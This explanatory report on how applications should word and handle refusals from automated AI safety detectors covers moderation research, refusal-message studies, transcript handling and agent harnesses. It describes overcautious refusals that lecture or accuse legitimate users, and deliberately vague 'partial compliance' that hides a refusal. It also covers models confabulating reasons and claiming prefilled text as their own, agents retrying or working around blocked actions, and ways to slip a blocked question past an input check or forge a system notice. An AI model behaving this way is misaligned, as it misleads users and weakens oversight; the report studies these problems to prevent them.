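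The researchers did not assign explanations at random. Moderators may explain removals more often to users who seem willing to learn, and communities that explain their removals may also have clearer rules. Regression can adjust for differences the researchers measured, but not for a moderator's private impression of a user. Users who leave after a removal have no later posts to remove, so a fall in removals doesn't always mean users have learned the rules.

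*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users within hours of a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand the reason for it, and 29% expressed some frustration. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again. The survey cannot show that the explanation caused those attitudes, and people with strong feelings about a removal may have been more likely to respond.

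Removal explanations on Reddit are often public, so they may also affect people who only read them. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2024), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, examined 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users over 13 months in two large communities, one for general questions and one for science. They matched users who had seen an explanation with similar users who had not. Those who had seen one later posted more and interacted more with others. Matching makes the groups more alike, but people who read removal explanations may already have been growing more active.

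The strongest causal evidence is about rules posted in advance. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (2019), Matias displayed the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions in Reddit's science community. This raised newcomers' compliance by more than eight percentage points and their participation by about 70%. The experiment shows that telling people the rules can change their behavior, but it did not test explanations given after a removal.

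### Undisclosed demotion

Social networks can also reduce the visibility of a post or account without telling the author, a practice users call shadowbanning. Like a weakened answer, a demoted post looks normal to the person it affects.

Twitter denied shadow banning users and sometimes attributed such restrictions to bugs. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021) tested that explanation in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, using data on more than 2.5 million profiles. They found that restricted accounts clustered among users who interacted with one another, a pattern that random bugs were statistically unlikely to produce. They could not see Twitter's decisions, so the study does not prove intent.

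Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadowbanned, and verified accounts were less likely. But in *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (2022), Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology reported that nearly one in ten American social media users believed they had been shadowbanned.

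Those two studies measured different things on different platforms, so subtracting one rate from the other would not show how many suspicions were mistaken. They still suggest a problem with defending hidden safeguards on the grounds that they are rarely triggered. Once users know that a service may secretly weaken its answers, they can suspect this whenever they get a poor one. Even if Anthropic's figure of 0.03% was right, a developer who got a bad answer could not tell whether it was among the 0.03%.

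### What carries over to private requests

The result about bots is probably the most useful for detector refusals. A provider cannot have a person explain every block, and the Reddit study found no sign that automated explanations worked less well than human ones. The survey's finding that many users did not understand their removals probably applies too, since the pharmacist cannot understand a block that comes with no reason.

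The fall in later removals on Reddit is harder to apply to a safety detector. On Reddit, an explanation can teach newcomers a rule they broke. Most people blocked by a detector for rare harms have broken no rule, so an explanation can only teach them how to avoid the detector. A pharmacist who learns to add "for a hospital patient" will be blocked less often, but so will a poisoner who learns to add the same phrase.

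A provider should check what got through before counting fewer repeat blocks as a success. Reddit's moderators and readers can still catch a bad post that passes the first check, but often only the user sees a private answer. An off-topic post also does much less damage than instructions for a weapon, so an error rate that suits a discussion site may be far too high for dangerous requests.

Because requests are private, other pharmacists cannot learn from a message that only one of them receives, so the provider has to publish its rules and examples of permitted questions elsewhere. Outside research is also harder, because researchers could check Twitter accounts for restrictions but cannot see how a model answered someone else's private question.

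### Choosing the level by harm and harmless users

More detail is worth giving when it helps harmless users more than it helps people who mean harm:

wrongful blocks × benefit of the detail > right blocks × added chance of success × harm of one success

In the earlier example of 5,000 wrongful blocks and 95 correct ones, naming the passage would save 50,000 minutes if it saved each harmless user ten. If it also raised each harmful user's chance of getting through by 0.1 percentage points, it would add about 0.095 successful harmful attempts. Naming the passage is then worthwhile if one such success does less damage than the loss of about 526,000 minutes, or a year, of someone's time, so it is clearly worthwhile when the harm is an insult but not when it is a mass poisoning.

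Nobody will know these quantities exactly, but rough estimates are enough to choose between levels:

| Harm if one request succeeds | Most blocked users are harmless | Most blocked users mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as an insult | Name the rule and the passage | Name the rule |
| Serious, such as a poisoning or a break-in to a company's network | Name the policy area and add that legitimate work can trigger the check | Name the policy area |
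| Catastrophic, such as a weapon that could kill thousands | Name the policy area | Report only that a check blocked the request |

Naming the policy area is usually safe even for catastrophic harms, because it adds almost nothing to an attacker's chance of success. The cell with the least detail is for unusual cases, such as an account that keeps submitting variants of a known attack. Until a provider has sampled its own blocked requests, it should use the column for mostly harmless users.

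No cell in the table permits hiding the intervention. A hidden safeguard reveals less, but it can also give a wrong answer to someone who will act on it. If a safeguard secretly weakened the answer about the painkiller, the pharmacist might rely on the wrong dose and harm a patient. If the block were visible, the pharmacist would at least know to check a reference book.

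## Wording the refusal message

After the provider and the developer decide how much to disclose, someone has to write the message the pharmacist will read. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 measured how people react to different refusals. Bare refusals, which give no reason, generally did worst. All four looked at refusals in a language model's own voice, so a developer has to work out which findings apply to a detector's message.

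### Bare refusals

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared a bare denial with three other styles of refusal, labelled factual, diverting and opinionated. One study covered requests the model was unable to meet, and the other covered requests its policies restricted. Participants found the bare denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

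Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured similar differences in *Let Them Down Easy!* Their 480 American participants each asked four chatbots two innocent-sounding questions apiece, such as "How do vaccines work?" The researchers assigned a motive for every question, so a participant might play a medical student or someone writing a speech against vaccines. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Each participant saw four full answers and one refusal in each of four styles, and rated every reply on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

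The table gives the average ratings that follow from the study's regression results.

| Style | What the reply does | Satisfaction | Frustration | Apparent transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Answers the question | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without saying that it refuses | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
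| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | Declines and stops | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

A direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer. Adding a reason or an alternative reduced that loss by only about 0.7 points, while partial compliance reduced it by about two.

The questions in this experiment sounded harmless, so a refusal was reasonably similar to a wrongful block. One group of participants met refusals only while playing people with harmless motives, which matches the pharmacist's situation. But the participants were role-playing and lost nothing when the chatbot refused, whereas the pharmacist has a prescription to check.

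*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) examines how people judge refusals of their own requests, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send one prompt to two models and pick the better reply. A trained classifier sorted the replies in 49,938 comparisons into ordinary answers, ethical refusals, which decline on grounds such as safety or law, and technical refusals, which cite something the model cannot do or does not know. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers.

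Much of that penalty has nothing to do with wording, because the voter often sees the refusal beside a reply that contains the answer, and prefers the answer. Comparing refusals with one another is more useful for writing a message. Among ethical refusals, an increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a win rate nine percentage points higher, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt with one 1.6 points higher. Longer refusals often contain a reason or an alternative, so the nine-point difference doesn't show that length itself helps, and padding a message probably won't help.

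How people judged a refusal also depended on what they had asked. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, and the rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of the time. The people a detector wrongly blocks are therefore likely to be the hardest to satisfy, whatever the message.

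### Reasons work while refusals are rare

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a reason still helps when a system refuses repeatedly. The 599 participants each read replies, some correct and some false, to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four. The refusal was a single sentence, "I'm unable to answer that question", with slightly different wording for one of the two models used. Half of the groups that saw refusals were also given a reason, which was that the system had found too little or conflicting information.

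Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale among people who were refused twice. Among those refused four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Repeated wording, as well as the frequency of refusals, may explain the result. People who received two refusals read each of the two reasons once, while people who received four read each reason twice. The second group may have grown tired of refusals, or may have recognised a stock sentence and stopped believing it. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, but both could apply to a detector that sends the same text every time.

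Even the lower rate, two refusals in 18 replies, is 11%, far above the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's shadow deployment flagged. Most people who read a reason for a refusal would therefore be seeing it for the first time. A biology student using Fable 5 at launch was much worse off than anyone in the experiment, and no message could have made up for that.

A safety reason may add less than the 0.68 points that a reason about missing knowledge added in Nahar and colleagues' study. Refusals about missing knowledge imply nothing about the person asking, so "I found conflicting information" is easier to accept than "this was flagged for possible biological harm". In Pasch's vote data, technical refusals also won twice as often as ethical ones, although the two kinds followed different prompts.

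A better message may also do little to improve people's overall opinion of the product. Overall ratings did not differ significantly among the five groups, which varied in how often, if ever, the system refused and whether it gave reasons. The stronger argument for giving a reason is that the pharmacist can act on it.

### Partial compliance and candour

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment liked partial compliance best of the refusals, whether they were playing harmless or harmful users. The researchers define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". It must contain no statement that anything is missing. The pharmacist might get a true and relevant reply that leaves out the dose, such as "High doses of this painkiller can injure the liver, and the risk depends on alcohol use, body weight and existing liver disease."

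The researchers write of "an illusion of compliance", and the illusion seems to have worked. When participants rated how transparent each reply seemed about what it disclosed, partial compliance scored 4.41, slightly above the 4.25 for refusals that openly gave a reason. Participants never saw a full answer to the same question, so they could not tell what the vague one left out, and a user survey cannot detect concealment that users don't notice.

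Another reason not to rely on satisfaction is that Nahar's participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A provider that chose its replies by satisfaction alone would give false answers instead of refusing.

The harm from concealing a refusal depends on what the user does with the answer. Someone who asks for classic jokes and gets a vague paragraph about humour loses little. The pharmacist, however, might assume the vague paragraph is everything the model knows and conclude that no firm toxic dose exists. Concealing the refusal is a hidden intervention of the kind Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5, and it doesn't become more acceptable because users like it.

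An open version would give the same general information and add, "This answer leaves out dose figures." Zheng and colleagues did not test one because their definition ruled out any such sentence. Their nearest equivalent was redirection, which scored 1.33 points lower on satisfaction. But redirection both included an explicit refusal and offered information further from the question, and either difference could explain the lower score.

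In Pasch's study, some replies raised an ethical concern and then attempted the task anyway. One said that it did not encourage gambling and then gave betting formulas. These replies won 27% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, while ethical refusals won 4%. Some of them withheld nothing, so the comparison overstates the benefit of openness. Still, it suggests that people mainly object to getting nothing, and that an honest label on a useful partial answer would lose much less than the full 1.33 points. A provider could test this by showing people the same partial answers with and without the label.

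Language models rarely write partial answers of this kind unprompted. Zheng's team tested nine models and found that they used partial compliance less than the other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked it lowest. A provider that wants open partial answers will therefore have to ask for them in the model's instructions or train the model to give them.

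### What a fixed text can and cannot do

Most applications show prewritten text after a block. This text cannot partially comply with a request, because that requires addressing the particular question. Only a model that reads the blocked request can do so, which in effect makes it a fallback model with narrower instructions. Its reply also needs checking, since it might contain what the detector was meant to stop.

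A fixed text can still improve on a bare refusal by stating the category from the reason record and pointing to a source of help that suits it. On Claude, a developer would need one text for each of the five categories and one for an empty category. Each text needs a second version for blocks that arrive partway through a reply, because the user has then seen an answer begin and disappear. That makes twelve texts, few enough for one person to check and a translator to handle properly.

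The alternative is to have a model write the refusal message each time. It could mention the user's actual topic, and the votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that people slightly prefer refusals that do. The risk is in what else the model would write. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given:

| Reason given for refusing | Share of refusals |
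|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| The model's rules or policies | 6% |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% |

The most common reason given for a refusal is that something is wrong with the request. A model asked to announce a detector's block, with no further guidance, might well present it as its own moral objection. Because most blocks are wrongful, most of these objections would go to people who had done nothing wrong. Models might object this way less often to harmless requests than to the harmful ones in the study, but a slightly more relevant message does not justify much risk of lecturing legitimate users such as pharmacists.

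Fixed text is therefore the better default. A developer who uses a model to write the message should give it the reason record and forbid it from saying anything about the cause that isn't in that record.

The worst choice is to write nothing. In 2% of Li and colleagues' cases, a provider's safety filter was triggered and the researchers received only an error instead of a reply. They call this "a maximally bare refusal".

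### Naming what stopped the request

"An automated check stopped this request" correctly attributes the block to the detector, whereas "I can't help with that" presents it as the model's decision. None of the studies of refusal messages described here compared the two wordings, but research on content moderation has varied who users think made a decision.

Molina and Sundar (2022), in *When AI moderates online content*, found that people trusted AI as much as humans to moderate content, but that this depended on what the mention of AI brought to mind. Trust was higher when people thought of machines as accurate and objective, and lower when they thought of machines as unable to judge nuance. The 676 participants used a system that classified posts containing hate speech or suicidal thoughts and named an AI, a human or both as the moderator, according to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much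 as humans for flagging problematic content*. Participants who could add their own terms to the AI's list of warning words trusted it as much as a human editor.

In another study, the same two researchers suggested fitting the message to the reader. According to Penn State, they would stress human involvement for people who distrust machines and accuracy for people who trust machines. A fixed refusal message has to serve both groups. Claiming accuracy would also be dishonest when most blocks are wrongful, as would mentioning human involvement when no person looked at the request.

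*Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) reports a two-day experiment on a simulated social network that varied which moderator was visible and how ambiguous the moderated comment was. People questioned an AI moderator more than a human one when the comment was ambiguous, but not when it was clearly harassment. The pharmacist's question is ambiguous, so a message that names an automated check will probably invite doubt.

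A pharmacist can reasonably doubt the safety check, because it is often wrong about dosing questions. One who doubts it will look the dose up elsewhere or report the block, but one who reads "I can't help with that" may conclude that a knowledgeable system considered the question and found it improper.

Naming the detector won't persuade somebody who thinks the block is mistaken. Unitary's *Human vs. Machine* summarises a study that compared moderation by an algorithm, by contractors and by a panel of experts. Agreeing with the decision mattered most to people's sense of legitimacy. Those who rated the algorithm highly tended to attach conditions, such as being able to appeal to a human. A message should mention human review only if somebody will carry it out.

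These results apply only loosely to detector refusals. Participants in the two experiments on visible moderators were judging decisions about posts and comments, and had not asked an urgent question of their own. A better reason to name the automated check in the message is that it did trigger the refusal.

A company wrote the detector's rules and chose its threshold, but the phrase "an automated check" may suggest that no one was responsible. The message should therefore make clear whose check it was. "Our automated check" works if the application's owner runs the detector. If another company runs it, "our AI supplier's automated check" is more accurate and also shows the hospital's software team whom to contact.

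### Four messages for the pharmacist

Suppose the hospital's application runs on Claude and has received the "bio" refusal record shown earlier. The developer is considering four messages.

> I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.

This is polite but misleading, because "I" suggests that the model considered the question and declined. The pharmacist also can't tell from it whether the subject is forbidden, the system misread the question or something has broken. Similar messages came last in both experiments that compared several styles. The apology doesn't fix these problems, and the newest models have largely stopped apologising. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in 4% or fewer by early 2026.

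> I can't assist with poisoning another person. If you are having thoughts of harming others, please seek professional help.

The pharmacist asked about neither of these things, and the record contains only a category of possible harm. The message is therefore an accusation without evidence. The offer of help makes the accusation worse, because it treats the question as a symptom. Li and colleagues found that when real models refused violent and sexual requests, some of their expressions of concern implied that the user might be mentally ill. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) likewise found that chatbot refusals tend to open with contrition and then raise the moral stakes.

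Tone matters even more if the person asking is planning an overdose. About 40% of the refusals on suicide and self-harm that Li and colleagues collected presented the act as wrong, although clinical guidance calls for a non-judgmental attitude. They did not measure how users reacted, but someone already ashamed is unlikely to benefit from more blame. This message would also offer that person help for the wrong problem.

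> We blocked your request because it didn't mention a patient. Please rephrase it and try again.

The developer made up both the cause and the remedy in this message, though they make it look like the most helpful of the four. Nothing in the record indicates that the request was blocked because it didn't mention a patient. Rephrasing may not work, since some requests fail in every wording, and the pharmacist could waste ten minutes rewriting. If the guess is right, the message also shows a poisoner how to get past the block.

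> An automated safety check flagged this request for possible biological harm and stopped it before the model answered. Legitimate medical questions can set off the same check. For dosing information, use your hospital's drug reference. If someone may have taken too much, call a poisons line or emergency services now.

The first three sentences include only what the reason record and Anthropic's documentation support. The pharmacist learns what the check did, that it doesn't imply wrongdoing, and where to find the dose. The message makes no claim about the reader's motives. "If someone may have taken too much" suits a colleague with a patient in front of them, a parent whose child has swallowed tablets, or a person who has taken an overdose, without requiring readers to say which they are. The message is about 330 characters long, within the 500 that Amazon's platform allows.

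The message has weaknesses. "Possible biological harm" is a strange description of a question about a painkiller, and some readers will still feel accused. "It placed the request in its biology category" would be gentler and just as true, but would explain less about why the check stopped the request. The sentence about dosing suits only a hospital application. A general chatbot should leave it out, or a student who asked about natural selection in giraffes would get advice about drug references. After a second or third block in the same session, the full paragraph will probably annoy readers, as the repeated reasons may have done in Nahar's experiment, so the application could then show only the first sentence, with a link to the rest.

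Before choosing a message, the developer should test it on people who have actually been blocked. Besides measuring satisfaction, the developer should check whether readers understood the message by asking them something like "What stopped your request?" If 60% answer correctly with one message and 70% with another, about 350 answers per message would usually be enough to detect the difference. The developer should also count how many people resend the same request several times, since a message that encourages useless retries may still get good ratings.

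## Continuing the conversation after a block

After reading the refusal message, the pharmacist might ask, "Why did you refuse?" How accurately the generating model can answer depends on what the application left in the transcript.

### What the model sees on the next turn

After a block, the application can leave nothing in the conversation history, or it can leave a fixed refusal saved as if the model had written it, the first half of a reply, or a note about the block. The replies in this table are made up, but a model could easily give any of them.

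| What the transcript contains | A likely reply to "why did you refuse?" | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the block | "I don't think I've refused anything. What would you like to know?" | Yes, but it baffles somebody who has just read a refusal |
| The question and a fixed refusal in the model's voice | "I declined because dosing information could be used for self-harm." | No, the model declined nothing and has made up the reason |
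| The question and half a reply | "Sorry, my answer was cut off. Liver damage can begin at..." | Partly, and the model may go on to write what the detector stopped |
| A note about the block | "An automated check stopped your question before I received it. I don't know what set it off." | Yes |

Some software produces the second case by default. Pydantic AI, a library for building agents, does not send a blocked prompt to the model and returns a refusal message as the response, according to Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*.

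*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a guessing game that helps explain how the made-up reason arises. A user asks a model to pick a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Some turns later, the user asks for the number. If the model runs without randomness until that point, every game reaches the same internal state. With randomness switched on for the last answer, one game may still produce a 7 and another a 3. The model therefore cannot have chosen either number earlier, and produced one because the question called for it.

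A user who asks "Why did you refuse?" likewise assumes that the model refused and had a motive, and the model supplies a motive that fits the conversation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such answers to confabulation, in which people sincerely give false explanations of their own behaviour.

### How often models accept words they did not write

Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment in which they showed models a detector's refusal and asked them to explain it. In the nearest experiments, researchers present other text as if the model had written it, then ask the model about it.

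In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) forced Claude models to respond to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident. When Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the earlier sentence, Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as intentional and made up an explanation of why it had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect, so the model seems to have been checking the word against its own earlier activations.

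A model is probably less likely to disown a refusal than to disown the word "bread". When it rereads a question about a toxic dose, its activations may already favor declining, so the saved refusal would seem to fit.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) inserted harmful openings into the replies of ten open-weight models and later asked the models whether they had meant what they said. Where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended 25.3% of the replies, on average. When they said they had not intended a reply, they mostly cited safety. Judging by safety would mislead them about a detector's refusal, because a safety-trained model might write the same kind of polite message. Models may therefore claim a detector's refusal as their own more than 25.3% of the time.

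More pointed questions don't necessarily help. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the larger Qwen3 models almost always answered no, even when the researchers had tampered with it.

The closest match to a saved refusal is a whole earlier turn that the model did not write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted turns in which a model seemed to state the opposite of its usual preference, such as choosing blockbuster games over indie ones. Claude Opus 4.5 never denied writing a genuine turn, but the published figures imply that it recognised only about 9% of the invented ones. In another 28% of cases, it returned to its usual preference without recognising that someone else had written the turn.

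A stock refusal also gives the model little to check. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose the better of two replies, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time when their original reasoning was still in the conversation. When the transcript contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every error. "I can't help with that" resembles a choice without reasoning, since it gives the model nothing to compare with its own reasoning.

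Training models to explain themselves has not solved this. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes such training, including a small test on refusals. In that test, changing the system prompt rarely turned an answer into a refusal, so the trained model never learned to predict this change. A detector refusal is even harder to explain because its cause lies outside the model.

Mistaking the detector's refusal for its own could also affect a model's later answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it saw that answer as its own, but not when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. A model that makes this mistake might therefore keep declining the pharmacist's related questions, including ones the detector would allow.

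### Why one block leads to another

A detector that scans the whole transcript processes the dosing question again on every turn. If the pharmacist next asks how to store insulin, the detector may therefore block that question too.

The developer can prevent this in four ways, which differ in what the pharmacist loses.

| Method | What the model sees next | What the pharmacist loses |
|---|---|---|
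| Remove the turn | The earlier conversation, with no sign of the block | The question and any patient details in it |
| Replace the turn | The earlier conversation and a placeholder or rewritten question | The original wording, so "and for children?" may make no sense |
| Clear the history | Only the new message | Everything, including the patient's age, allergies and earlier answers |
| Check only the latest message | The full conversation, including the blocked question | Nothing |

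Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, replaces the user's text in the history when Amazon's guardrail blocks a request. Strands Agents' *Guardrails* explains that this keeps follow-up questions from triggering the same block. The default replacement is "[User input redacted.]". Strands can also replace a blocked reply, but only if the developer turns that on.

Strands also has an option to check only the latest user message, which is off by default and can reduce costs in long conversations. The risk is that the blocked question stays where the model can read it. "Please answer my last question" contains nothing dangerous, so it could pass an input detector and lead the model to answer the blocked question. An application that checks only new messages should therefore also replace the blocked text or check the model's reply.

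Replacing the turn is usually the best default because it keeps the patient's history and shows the model that something is missing. A neutral placeholder is safer than an automatic paraphrase, which could lead the model to answer a question the pharmacist never asked. The pharmacist's screen should still show the original text so they can copy the harmless parts into a new message.

If the insulin question is still blocked after this change, the trigger may be elsewhere, such as in an attached file. The application can then offer to leave out the file. It should clear the whole history only as a last resort, and it should warn the pharmacist first, who may otherwise assume that the conversation still includes the patient's allergy.

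Developers should check that the replacement was saved in the history. In Pydantic's software, input checks can run in sequence. If one check removes a patient's personal details and a later one blocks the request, the cleaned version is never saved and the original stays in the history.

### Replies that stop halfway

An output detector might stop a reply to a pharmacist after the words "Adults can develop serious liver damage after taking more than". The pharmacist has already read those words, so deleting them would not keep them secret. But leaving them without a label saying the reply was cut off could mislead someone, especially if the reply stops after giving a dose but before warning that the harmful dose is lower for some patients.

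*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) gives a sensible rule for replies that break off. The application should either withdraw the partial text everywhere it appeared, or keep it, mark it as partial and have the model continue. It should never show or store the text as a complete answer. After a detector refusal with no fallback, it is better to withdraw the text and briefly explain why it disappeared.

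Holding text back until the detector has checked it avoids the problem but adds a delay. With Pydantic's version of this setting, if a reply takes 10 seconds to write and one second to check, the pharmacist sees nothing for 11 seconds. A faster setting runs the input check while the model is replying. If the check blocks the request midway through the reply, the software sends a signal that the application can use to remove the text. If the whole reply has already been sent, the software raises an error instead, so the application must handle both cases.

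When a fallback model takes over, what it receives depends on whether the reply was streaming. Anthropic handles the two cases differently:

| Type of request | What the user has seen | What the fallback model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming | The partial reply, which stays on screen | The request and the text of the partial reply, but not the first model's reasoning or tool calls |
| Non-streaming | Nothing | The request alone |

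With streaming, one model can start a sentence about the dose and another can finish it without access to the reasoning behind the opening. The experiments on inserted text suggest that the second model may later describe the whole reply as its own. Without streaming, the fallback model starts the reply afresh, so the same question can get a different answer depending on whether streaming is on.

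For medical questions, a fresh answer is safer. A developer who writes the retry by hand can discard the partial text, send the original request to the fallback model and replace what was on screen. This takes some extra time and repeats some text, but a single model then writes the whole answer.

Developers who let Claude continue the reply must keep the marker that the API inserts where the models change. On the next turn, they should send it back in the same place, keep the visible text, and drop the first model's reasoning and any calls it made to the application's own tools. For about an hour, later requests that allow fallback usually go straight to the fallback model, and those turns carry no new marker. A user who asks "Why did you refuse?" may therefore reach a model that answered the pharmacist's question and never refused anything.

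### Agents and their unfinished actions

To answer one request, a hospital agent might open a patient's record, check the stock of a medicine and place an order. If a detector stops the agent partway, the agent may already have taken some of those actions.

The program that runs a model's actions and stores its conversation is called a harness. Joshi turned the design decisions behind one such program, Crewroom, into rules that a developer can test. Three concern refusals:

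| Rule | Status in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| A blocked or refused reply never appears as an answer, and any of its actions that have not started do not run | Tested |
| The message to the user names the true reason and whose rule it was | Open |
| The model learns which actions did run | Tested |

"Tested" means that a check of the rule passed in Crewroom, which Joshi built. The checks used scripted replies that imitated refusals, and they never forced a real one. They show that one program can follow the rules under controlled conditions, but they don't show that other agents do.

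Crewroom broke the second rule in a trial run. It reported a refusal as an empty reply and asked the model again, so the user would not have learned that the model had refused. Joshi therefore marks the whole refusal item as failed in an assessment of the program. Joshi also warns against linking to the wrong company's policy. If Amazon's filter blocked the hospital's request, sending the pharmacist to Anthropic's rules would waste their time and direct any complaint to the wrong company.

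The rule about completed actions matters because many harnesses start read-only actions before the model finishes its reply, so the agent may have opened the patient's record by the time the block arrives. If the harness reports to the model that nothing ran, the model will repeat that error when the pharmacist asks whether it looked at the record. Fallback can cause the same problem because developers drop the first model's tool calls from the next turn. If one of those calls has already run, the harness has to report it separately.

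Retries need more care when actions have consequences. Pydantic warns that if a check rejects the result of an action and prompts the model to try again, the action runs a second time. This might do harm if the action orders a medicine, though not if it only looks up the stock.

After a model's safety refusal, Crewroom asks the model once to continue and includes a note about what happened. Crewroom asks up to five times after a content filter's block. Five attempts are hard to justify for a detector refusal, because Anthropic warns that sending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal, and repeated attempts could make a pharmacist look like someone probing the detector.

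A detector can also block a single action and let the agent continue. Pydantic then returns the refusal message as the result of the action, so that the agent can explain the problem or try another approach. Joshi argues that a bare "denied" makes retries and workarounds more likely. The message should state who refused and that the action did not take place, and for strict rules it should also forbid workarounds. Crewroom passed the tests for the first two of these parts. It is still unknown whether models obey the wording or try the same action in another form. Crewroom also stops the agent after several refusals, but Joshi had no evidence for choosing the number of refusals.

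Agents that delegate work need the same arrangements for their helpers. Anthropic's fallback setting does not apply to model calls made from inside a tool, so a helper's request can be refused with no fallback even when the main agent has one. The helper should report the block and its reason to the main agent, which might otherwise conclude from the missing result that no information exists.

### A note that tells the model about the block

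The application can add a note like this to the model's context, filling in the parts in braces:

> This notice comes from the application, not from you or the user. An automated safety check run by {company} stopped {the user's last request before you received it / your last reply partway through}. You did not make this decision. Reported category: {category, or "none given"}. No other reason is available. Actions that ran before the block: {list, or "none"}. Actions that did not run: {list, or "none"}. If the user asks about the block, give these facts and say that you do not know the specific cause. Do not guess at it or suggest wording to get past the check. The block does not show that the user meant harm. Keep helping with other questions.

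The facts should come directly from the reason record and the harness's log. With this note, the model can answer "why did you refuse?" even after the application has removed the question it refused. It can also continue an agent's task without repeating finished actions.

Models seem to use such markers. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in some inserted turns. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that it had not written those turns, and removing them substantially changed how often models claimed the text as their own. A plain label should be a more dependable clue than these leftover tags.

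A user could imitate the note by typing one that claims the safety check approved a dangerous request. The application should therefore put the real note in a part of the context that users cannot write to, and tell the model to ignore notices that appear anywhere else. The note should omit the blocked question, which could trigger the detector again. It should contain only what the provider is willing to show the user, since the model may repeat anything in it.

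Even with a correct note, the model may make up a cause for the block. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that models could often tell that researchers had inserted a concept into their activations but then named the wrong one. Similarly, a model might correctly report the block and then tell the pharmacist that the word "damage" caused it. The model might also become more cautious with the pharmacist's later questions, despite the sentence about not meaning harm.

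Developers can measure both problems before relying on the note. They could take 50 wrongly blocked questions, prepare the four kinds of transcript for each, and ask about the block in three ways in each transcript, which gives 600 replies. Reviewers would count the replies that give a cause missing from the reason record. They would then ask a harmless follow-up question in each conversation and count how often the model declines it. If the note does not clearly reduce invented reasons, the application should answer questions about the block with fixed text instead of passing them to the model.

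## Offering another route to an answer

After an honest refusal message, the pharmacist still needs the dosage information. The service can send the question to a less capable model, or have a model write an answer that leaves out the dangerous detail. It can also suggest a related question that the policy allows, or refer the pharmacist to a person or another service.

| Route | What the pharmacist gets | What the provider risks |
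|---|---|---|
| Fallback to a weaker model | Probably the dose, with a higher chance of mistakes | The weaker model may know enough to do harm |
| A limited answer | General facts about liver damage, without the figure | The model may misjudge which details are safe |
| A suggested question | An answer to something else, such as how hospitals treat an overdose | The suggestion may be useless, or may show an attacker what gets through |
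| A person or service | The right answer, possibly after a delay | The contact may be closed or out of date |

Falling back to a weaker model gives the pharmacist the most help, but it protects people only from things the weaker model cannot do. An older model cannot give a weapon-maker the extra help that Fable 5 could. But the toxic dose of a common painkiller is in reference books, and a poisoner would probably get the same figure from either model. When information is dangerous whichever model provides it, the fallback model needs its own detector, or the provider should choose another route.

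### How Claude chooses a fallback model

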